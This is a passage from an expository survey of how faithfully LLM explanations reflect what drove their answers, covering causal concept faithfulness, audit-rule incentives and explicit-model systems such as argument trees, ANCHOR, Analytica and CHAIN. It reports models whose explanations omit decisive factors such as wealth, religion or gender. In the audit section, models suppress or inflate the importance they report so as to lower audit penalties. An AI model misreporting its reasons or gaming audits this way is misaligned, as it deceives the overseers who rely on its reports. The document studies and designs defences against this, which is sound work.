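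### Causal concept faithfulness

Most explanations mention some factors and leave out others, without giving weights. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) uses these mentions in a three-part measure called *causal concept faithfulness*.

- **The causal effect of a concept.** A second language model edits the question to change one concept, such as a person's gender, and leaves the rest alone. The effect is the average distance between the model's answers before and after the edit. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
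- **The explanation-implied effect.** This is the share of explanations, for both the original and the edited questions, that present the concept as a reason for the answer.
- **Faithfulness.** This is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in a question. It is high when the explanations mostly cite the concepts with large effects.

One question describes a low-income man and a rich man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to say which of them is generally incompetent, or that it can't tell.

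| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited the concept that hardly mattered and never cited the one that did. Their faithfulness score was −0.34. The correlation across the three concepts alone is −0.50, but three concepts are too few for a reliable estimate, so the method also uses the model's results on other questions, which pulls the score towards the average.

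GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.72, even though wealth, which had three quarters as much effect as its top reason, almost never appeared in its explanations. The correlation can therefore be high despite a serious omission, and Matton and colleagues recommend checking which concepts are missing as well as the score.

The explanations had two kinds of omission. When the edit swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help, but its explanations did not mention this bias. When the edit removed all mention of wealth, both GPT models often picked the man asking for help. Before the edit, they had almost always declined to choose, explaining that the question was ambiguous. The mention of wealth had evidently contributed to these refusals, probably because safety training makes models cautious about social groups. This second kind of omission is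 arguably less harmful, but the explanations are still misleading.

On 30 questions about social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The margins of error are wide enough that the models' ranking could easily be different. In one medical case, about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, Claude's answer depended most on her mental state when she arrived, with an effect of 0.32. Its explanations never mentioned her mental state but always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

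GPT-4o wrote the edits, which sometimes contained errors. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, because changing one of two clues that support the same answer may have little effect on it.

All three models date from 2024 or earlier. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated search for unmentioned influences in seven mostly newer models, using decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion. When this changed its decision, it cited religion only 12% of the time and instead described the same debts as manageable in one version of the application and too high in the other. The effects in the hiring task were also about three to five points. A factor that changes one decision in thirty usually makes no difference,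 so it will rightly be missing from most explanations, and influences this small can be detected only over many cases.

### Why checking the important factors can reward silence

Each check of a factor takes several runs, so an auditor with a limited budget can't check every factor. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking mainly the factors the model calls important gives the model an incentive to under-report.

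Let Δ be the probability that replacing a factor changes the model's answer, and let p be the importance the model reports for it, from 0 to 1. The auditor replaces the factor n times and records D, the share of replacements that changed the answer. The *Counterfactual Brier Score* charges a penalty of (p − D)² for each factor checked. On average, this penalty is

(p − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/n

The first term is zero for a truthful report. The second term, c, comes from sampling noise and applies even to a truthful report, because D rarely equals Δ exactly after a few replacements. If the auditor decides what to check without looking at the report, nothing the model writes affects c, so a truthful report gets the lowest penalty.

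Now suppose the auditor divides k checks among the factors in proportion to their reported importance. The expected penalty becomes

Σ k × (pⱼ / total of all p) × [(pⱼ − Δⱼ)² + cⱼ]

A factor reported as zero is not checked, so it has no cost. Any other report has a cost, because c is positive whenever Δ is strictly between 0 and 1.

For the bridge, suppose replacing the contractor's record changes the answer 60% of the time and replacing the permit changes it 20% of the time. The auditor can run one check of three replacements, so c is 0.080 for the record and 0.053 for the permit.

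| Reported importance of record and permit | Penalty if the check follows the report | Penalty if each factor is equally likely to be checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.2 (the truth) | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.247 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.267 |

When the report determines whether the auditor runs a check, the best strategy is to report all zeros, because under the paper's convention such a report leads to no checks. Always running the check doesn't remove the problem, because a report that omits the record and mentions only the permit still does better than a truthful one.

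A bonus B for every reported factor that the auditor checks creates the opposite problem, because the model can gain by reporting factors that have no influence. If it reports such a factor at p and the auditor checks it, the model receives B minus a penalty of p², which is a net gain for any p below √B.

The solution that Zhang and colleagues propose is to set aside a fixed share of the budget, α, for checks spread evenly over all factors, and let the rest follow the report. In the example, silence now costs 0.267α, while the truth still costs about 0.07. The truth wins once α exceeds about 27%. With ten replacements per check there is less noise, and 10% is enough. In general, the truth beats silence when

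α > 1 / (1 + B), where B = (ΣΔⱼ × ΣΔⱼ²) / (m × ΣΔⱼcⱼ)

Here m is the number of factors, and B no longer stands for the bonus. Factors that always or never change the answer add no noise, so if most factors are of this kind, a small share is enough.

The formula compares truthful reporting only with reporting nothing. Smaller distortions can still reduce the penalty slightly. In the bridge example with a share of 30%, reporting the permit at about 0.22 draws some checks away from the noisier record and lowers the penalty by about 0.3%, which is small enough for an auditor to accept.

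### What simulated and real models did

Zhang and colleagues first simulated an agent that always picks the report with the lowest expected penalty, using influences measured in five Qwen and DeepSeek models on four sets of questions.

| How the auditor chooses checks | Factors reported truthfully |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the report | 63.1% |
| In proportion to the report, with a bonus | 36.5% |
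| 10% spread evenly, the rest by the report | about 98% |
| Without regard to the report | 100% |

The first figure probably understates the problem. Zero is the truthful report for a factor with no influence, and with the bonus the agent exaggerated exactly 63.1% of the factors, which the paper describes as having no influence. If these are the same factors, then without the bonus the agent hid every factor that mattered. Two other scoring rules gave a similar pattern, so it comes from the choice of checks, not this particular score.

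The real models were less strategic. When Zhang and colleagues showed them a list of possible reports with the expected reward for each, they nearly always picked suppression under proportional checks and the truth under independent ones, which mostly shows that they can find the largest number in a list. They adapted much less when they had only a description of the rules. Over repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, they suppressed more under proportional checks, as predicted. A model trained on such scores would have far more opportunity to learn to do this.

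Models also leave out important factors when the prompt gives them no incentive to. In one question, Helen does badly on the maths part of an engineering interview, John does well, and the model has to say who is good at maths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "John" and rated the importance of the candidates' identity, including gender, as zero, but changing their identity changed its answer. The prompt had asked for honest ratings, yet an auditor who relied on those ratings would not have checked that factor.

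## Computing the answer from the explicit model

The checks so far compare the language model's answer with one that somebody calculates afterwards. Alternatively, the language model can write only the explicit model, which a computer then runs, and the system reports the result. The stated answer is then always the implied answer.

Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) introduced this design for chains of thought in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A language model splits a question into simpler ones in English and writes code for each, in Python or in a language for logic or planning. An ordinary interpreter or planner then runs the code to get the answer, whereas the traces that Leng and colleagues audited only looked like the record of a program. The paper reports that this method was more accurate than standard chain-of-thought prompting on nine of ten benchmarks.

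*Logic-LM* (2023), a similar system for logical reasoning, guarantees faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct". A correct formulation matters for getting the right answer, but it isn't necessary for faithfulness. If a model misreads a number in the pencil problem, the answer is wrong, but it still comes from the program, and a reader can find the mistake in the code.

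Unlike the pencil problem, most forecasts and disputed claims have no definite method of solution, so the language model also has to select the relevant considerations and weight them.

### Arguments for and against a claim

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) extends the design to disputed claims. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each one. A fixed rule combines the scores, and the system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5.

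The scored arguments form a *quantitative bipolar argumentation framework*, which has four parts:

- a set of arguments, including the claim itself
- an attack relation, which lists the pairs in which one argument attacks another
- a support relation, which does the same for support and shares no pairs with the attack relation
- a base score between 0 and 1 for every argument, which is its strength before anyone considers the others

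Freedman and colleagues use only trees, with the claim at the root. Their main rule, DF-QuAD, works from the leaves to the root. If an argument's supporters have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, their combined strength is

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

or zero if there are none. The attackers' combined strength, T, follows the same formula. An argument with base score v then has a final strength of

v + (1 − v)(S − T) if S is at least T, and v − v(T − S) otherwise.

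Here is a small tree for the bridge, with invented base scores.

| Argument | Role | Base score | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor lost its best crew last year | Attacks the argument about the record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The contractor has a good record | Supports the claim | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| The permit came early | Supports the claim | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Few such projects finish on time | Attacks the claim | 0.9 | 0.9 |
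| The bridge will open on time | Claim | 0.5 | 0.34 |

The argument about the loss of the crew reduces the strength of the record to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. The combined support is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.58. The attack is 0.9, which exceeds the support by 0.32, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.32, or 0.34, and the system labels it false. Without the argument about the crew, the final strength would be 0.48.

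The 0.34 is an argument strength, not a 34% chance of opening on time. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which describes a system built on the same kind of framework, calls such strengths comparison scores rather than calibrated probabilities. It also notes that the framework doesn't determine the base scores, so an assessor has to supply them. Bayes' rule requires a figure for how often late projects have contractors with good records, while DF-QuAD requires only a number for how convincing the argument is.

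In the original system, the model that writes the arguments also scores them. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead has three small models write the arguments and GPT-4o mini score them. In an example about how many Americans go to college, two obviously invented arguments were scored at 0.05 and so had little effect. The claim's final score was 0.837, which correctly classified it as true. GPT-4o mini had classified the same claim as false when it reasoned in ordinary prose.

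### What the arguments add to accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, on 500 claims from each of three sets of questions. Half the claims were true. In one version of their system, the claim starts with a neutral score of 0.5, so its final score depends only on the arguments. In another, it starts at the model's own confidence in the claim. The table shows the seven models' average accuracy when each claim has one supporting and one attacking argument.

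| Method | Common misconceptions | Multi-step questions | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.4% | 66.4% | 60.4% |
| Model's confidence in the claim | 72.4% | 65.4% | 59.1% |
| Chain of thought | 74.3% | 67.7% | 62.3% |
| Arguments, starting from 0.5 | 66.6% | 59.6% | 55.1% |
| Arguments, starting from the model's confidence | 73.6% | 66.1% | 58.1% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably with a chain of thought. This is roughly true of the last row, although it trails by four points on medicine. But the last row is also within about a point of the second row, which uses no arguments. When the answer is computed from the arguments alone, accuracy is five to seven points lower than when the model is asked directly. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from a number that the arguments don't explain.

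One of their examples, the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, has the same problem. The system gives the claim a strength of 0.75, based on a supporting argument at 0.85 and an attacking argument at 0.70. DF-QuAD would give only 0.575 if the claim started at 0.5. To reach 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the two arguments added only about 0.04.

### Bayesian networks with the model's own factors

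*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also takes its considerations from the language model, but combines them with Bayesian networks. The system compares two possible outcomes of a situation. It has a language model write many sentences for and against each outcome, extracts the factors they mention, and groups these by theme. At this point the model has received only the general scenario, not the particular condition in question, so that the details of the case don't bias the list of factors.

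Given a condition, ANCHOR searches for factors that might apply. The model votes several times on which ones do, then reviews the selection. ANCHOR puts the selected factors into two networks. One is a naive Bayes network, like the one for the bridge. The other adds hidden variables so that factors with a common theme don't count as independent evidence. The answer is a weighted average of the two networks' results.

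The networks need the probability of each factor given each outcome. Qiu and colleagues instead ask the model for the probability of the outcome given the factor and use that number as a substitute. In the naive Bayes network this gives the right likelihood ratio if the two outcomes are equally likely at the start, which is what ANCHOR assumes. It fails badly when they aren't. For the bridge, the chance of opening on time is 25% given the record alone and about 18% given the permit alone. Used as ANCHOR uses them, these numbers give

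(1/3) × (2/9) = 2/27

or about 7%, when the right answer is 40%. Both clues favour opening on time, but each number already includes the low base rate, so the clues end up counting against it.

In the main test, systems had to judge which of two conditions better supports an outcome, or whether both support it equally. With Qwen2.5-72B, ANCHOR had an F1 score of 0.606. The same model scored 0.470 when it stated probabilities directly and 0.311 when it reasoned first, which is below the 0.333 expected from random guessing. BIRD, an earlier system with fewer factors and a single network, scored 0.526. ANCHOR's improvement is real, but the test measures only whether the probabilities are in the right order, so a system that always gave 90% where it should give 60% could still score well.

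When Qiu and colleagues also replaced the language model's probabilities with estimates from frequencies, the score fell from 0.596 to 0.483, so the model's probabilities matter a great deal. They warn that the networks can contain the language model's biases and invented structures. Their system also rarely declines to answer, so it can give a confident wrong answer when "unknown" would have been better.

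### Soft propositions

In *Analytica*, a system for forecasting, the explicit model is a tree of claims with a degree of belief attached to each one. Cheng, Richardson and Chin (2026), in *Analytica*, call this *soft propositional reasoning*. One agent splits a proposition, such as "buying Nvidia shares and holding them for a year is the best strategy", into smaller ones that are easier to check. Other agents research these and give each a score from 0 to 1. The system then works back up the tree, calculating each parent's score from its children's:

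parent = β₀ + β₁ × child₁ + β₂ × child₂ + …

A language model chooses the coefficients. Suppose the bridge proposition has two children with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, and β₀ is zero. The bridge proposition then scores 0.60 if both coefficients are 0.4, but 0.30 if both are 0.2.

The argument for a linear rule is that it averages out errors. If ten independent estimates each have a weight of 0.1, the result has a tenth of the variance of a single estimate. But if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the result has 55% of a single estimate's variance, and adding more estimates cannot bring it below half. Estimates from the same language model may well share errors, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that ensuring independence is an open problem.

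They tested the system on 736 questions from financial and prediction markets, using OpenAI's o3 with three ways of researching a proposition.

| Research method | Without Analytica | With Analytica's linear rule | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic web search | 53.9% | 65.6% | $0.02 → $0.26 |
| Code notebook with data sources | 62.0% | 70.1% | $0.07 → $1.36 |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 63.0% | 71.1% | $4.02 → $14.10 |

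Spending more on the same question doesn't explain the whole gain, since a method that combined several trees of reasoning cost $0.55 with basic search and reached only 60.7%. The linear rule's answers also varied less between runs.

Cheng and colleagues compared the linear rule with a version in which a language model reads the children's reports and scores and writes the parent's score itself. This version was only one to two and a half points less accurate, but its answers hardly changed when the researchers added random noise to the children's scores, because it relied mainly on the text of the reports. A user would see a tree of scores in both versions, even though in the language model's version the children's scores had little effect on the answer.

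### A network between the model and the user

In all these systems, the language model designs the explicit model and supplies its inputs. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes having an institution design it instead. In this "Glassbox" framework, experts and legal authorities specify a Bayesian network in advance. A language model reads the documents in a case and proposes values for the network's variables, the network calculates the result, and a language model turns that result into prose. Leonelli hasn't built the system.

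The language model's findings enter the network as *virtual evidence*, so each one shifts a probability without fixing it. Suppose the network gives a 10% chance that an unemployed applicant for benefits has a regular income, and the language model finds a passage suggesting one, with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 31%. Treating the finding as certain would raise the probability to 100%, even if the language model had misread a bank statement.

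Leonelli illustrates the process with an invented application. The language model finds that the applicant is unemployed but also finds weak signs of regular income. The network flags the conflict, and the language model rechecks the evidence and concludes that there is no income. The final trace gives 0.91 for unemployment, 0.83 for no income, 0.97 for residency, 0.88 for sufficient contributions, and 0.87 for eligibility. If the law requires all four conditions, eligibility can't be more probable than the least probable of them, which is 0.83. So either the network allows exceptions or the figures are inconsistent. The example is only a sketch, but an applicant could raise this kind of objection only with an explicit trace, not a bare "eligible".

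Leonelli lists five unsolved problems:

- mapping ordinary language onto the network's variables, when one phrase can fit several variables or none
- finding a network that fits the data and is also legally defensible, since past decisions may have applied the law wrongly
- turning a language model's output into valid evidence for a network, because token probabilities measure something else
- deciding who specifies the network, who may change it, and how people can challenge it
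- reusing work from one field in another, so that every new use doesn't need its own project

The mapping problem can make the whole method fail. If the language model regularly misses passages that show a condition is met, even a sound network will calculate wrong answers, and inspecting the network's structure will not uncover the error. Leonelli adds that a badly specified network still produces coherent traces, which institutions may trust more than a bare answer from a language model.

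### The 0.84 forecast

CHAIN, a forecasting system, makes it harder to say what the explicit model explains, because it averages a calculated answer with one from a language model. As Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, describe it, a language model first turns a collection of documents into a graph. Each arrow means that one thing causes, enables or prevents another, and has a strength from 0 to 1. For a given question, the system finds chains of arrows that lead to the event. It multiplies the strengths along each chain, with adjustments for how old and how distant the evidence is, and drops chains that overlap too much. It combines the supporting chains with the same formula that DF-QuAD uses for supporters, does the same for the opposing chains, and turns the difference into a causal estimate. The final answer is

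α × causal estimate + (1 − α) × language model's estimate

where α grows with the amount of causal evidence, up to a limit of 0.60.

One question was whether IBM would launch a product called "Sovereign Core" by the end of February 2026. The language model put the chance at 0.35 when asked directly and at 0.60 inside CHAIN, where it had also read material from the graph. The system found 39 chains, 34 of which supported the launch, and calculated a causal estimate of 0.99999. Blending this with the model's estimate of 0.60 gave 0.60 × 0.99999 + 0.40 × 0.60, or 0.84, and IBM did launch the product.

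The graph explains why the answer rose from 0.60 to 0.84, but the limit on α mostly determines how far it rose, because the causal estimate is so close to 1. With a limit of 0.40, the same chains would have given 0.76. No calculation explains the other input to the blend, the language model's 0.60. If that number had stayed at 0.35, the blend would have been 0.74.

The 0.99999 is also less impressive than it looks, because the formula treats the 39 chains as independent evidence. It would still return 0.99997 if each chain had a confidence of only 0.3. Chains about the same company in the same documents are unlikely to be that independent, even after the system drops those that share too many arrows. According to CHAIN's own summary, the evidence supported IBM's expansion into this kind of product, which is a much weaker claim than a launch under one particular name.

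The IBM case had unusually rich evidence. With DeepSeek-V3 on eight sets of questions, CHAIN found no usable chain for 49% of the forecasts, so the language model alone supplied those answers. The causal estimate's average weight across all forecasts was about 22%. Accuracy fell by only 0.1 points when Liu and colleagues randomly shuffled the strengths of the arrows, but by 5.4 points when they reversed the arrows. A user's objection to an arrow's direction therefore matters more than an objection to its strength, which usually makes little difference.

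CHAIN forecasts better than the models it uses. Across three models and the eight sets of questions, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.5% and the Brier score improved from 0.253 to 0.202. Since the language model also reads material from the graph, some of this gain may come from better information rather than the calculation.

### Testing "faithful by construction"

An early version of *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lyu and colleagues, called its method "faithful by construction". To a user, this suggests that the explicit model shows why the system gave its answer, which is true only if the explicit model produces the answer by itself. It does in that paper, in the argument trees, in ANCHOR and in Analytica's linear rule, but not in CHAIN or in the version of Analytica that doesn't use most of its own scores.

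The user must also be able to tell what the calculation uses. In an argument tree, as in a Copper program, the calculation uses the numbers and the links but never the text. The contractor's record gets its weight from a score of 0.8 that a language model gave it, and the tree doesn't show why the model chose that score. When a language model then summarizes the result in prose, as in Leonelli's proposal, the summary is a new rationale and may misdescribe the calculation.

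The most doubtful premise is that the language model didn't derive the factors and numbers from a conclusion it had already reached. Amonkar and colleagues found programs whose answers came from such a conclusion, and nothing in these designs prevents this. A model that already predicts the bridge will be late can give the supporting arguments low scores. Analytica's language model chooses coefficients for children whose scores it already has, so it can choose them to produce a particular result. In either case, the program computes the answer exactly, but the reasons are still a post-hoc rationalisation.

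Some design choices reduce this risk. Freedman and colleagues ask for arguments on both sides, and ANCHOR lists its factors before the model sees the case. An auditor could also have the model score the same argument twice, once after telling it that the bridge opened on time and once after telling it that the bridge was late. The contractor's record is equally good evidence either way, so if the score changes, it must partly reflect the conclusion.

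Even if every premise holds, the explicit model explains only the system's answer, which may differ from the language model's own. When asked directly, Mixtral called the Kepler claim false, but the claim came out true in the argument tree built from Mixtral's own arguments and scores, so the tree doesn't explain why Mixtral said "false". When the system computes its answer from the explicit model, an auditor misses this warning sign unless they also ask the language model for its own answer and compare the two.

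### Changing a premise and seeing the result

The better argument for these systems is that users can contest them. In *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026), an online version of the argument trees, users can change an argument's base score with a slider or add their own arguments, and the system recalculates the answer. The trees have at most two levels of generated arguments to avoid overwhelming users.

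Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, adding an argument for a claim or raising such an argument's base score never lowers the claim's strength, and that doing either with an argument against the claim never raises it. In one of their examples, the system had wrongly classified a claim as false because of a fallacious attacking argument, and lowering that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected the verdict. A chain of thought offers no such guarantee, since the model may or may not change its answer when a user objects.

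However, the guarantee can hold even when a user's change has no effect. If one attacker has a strength of 1, the combined attack is 1 whatever the other attackers' scores are, so refuting one of the others doesn't change it. Freedman and colleagues show that another rule, quadratic energy, satisfies a stricter version of the guarantee. In Analytica, a user can change a score and ask what follows, but the system calls the language model again to update the parents. If the model produces new coefficients, the new answer reflects those as well as the user's change.

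A user who is wrong can also change an answer by contesting it, just as easily as one who is right. On the multi-step questions, trees that started from 0.5 were right about 596 times in 1,000, compared with about 677 for a chain of thought. To make up the difference, users would have to correct 81 of the 404 wrong answers, or one in five, without overturning any right ones. A specialist reviewing a few important cases might manage this, but someone who just dislikes the verdict probably won't. Freedman and colleagues had not yet tested their system with users.

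Starting the claim at the model's own confidence removes most of the accuracy loss but makes the claim harder for the user to contest. If the claim starts at 0.95 and has one attacker and no supporters, the attacker needs a strength above 0.47 to bring it below 0.5. The user can lower the 0.95 directly, but it comes with no reason they could refute. A slightly less accurate system with premises people can challenge may be the better choice for a benefits decision, where they have a right to appeal, but it has little advantage for a private forecast that nobody will contest.

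All these corrections apply to one case at a time. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that builds general argument frameworks from policy documents and applies them to individual cases. Correcting a general framework can also change future decisions, so a single correction may prevent or cause many errors, depending on whether it is right.
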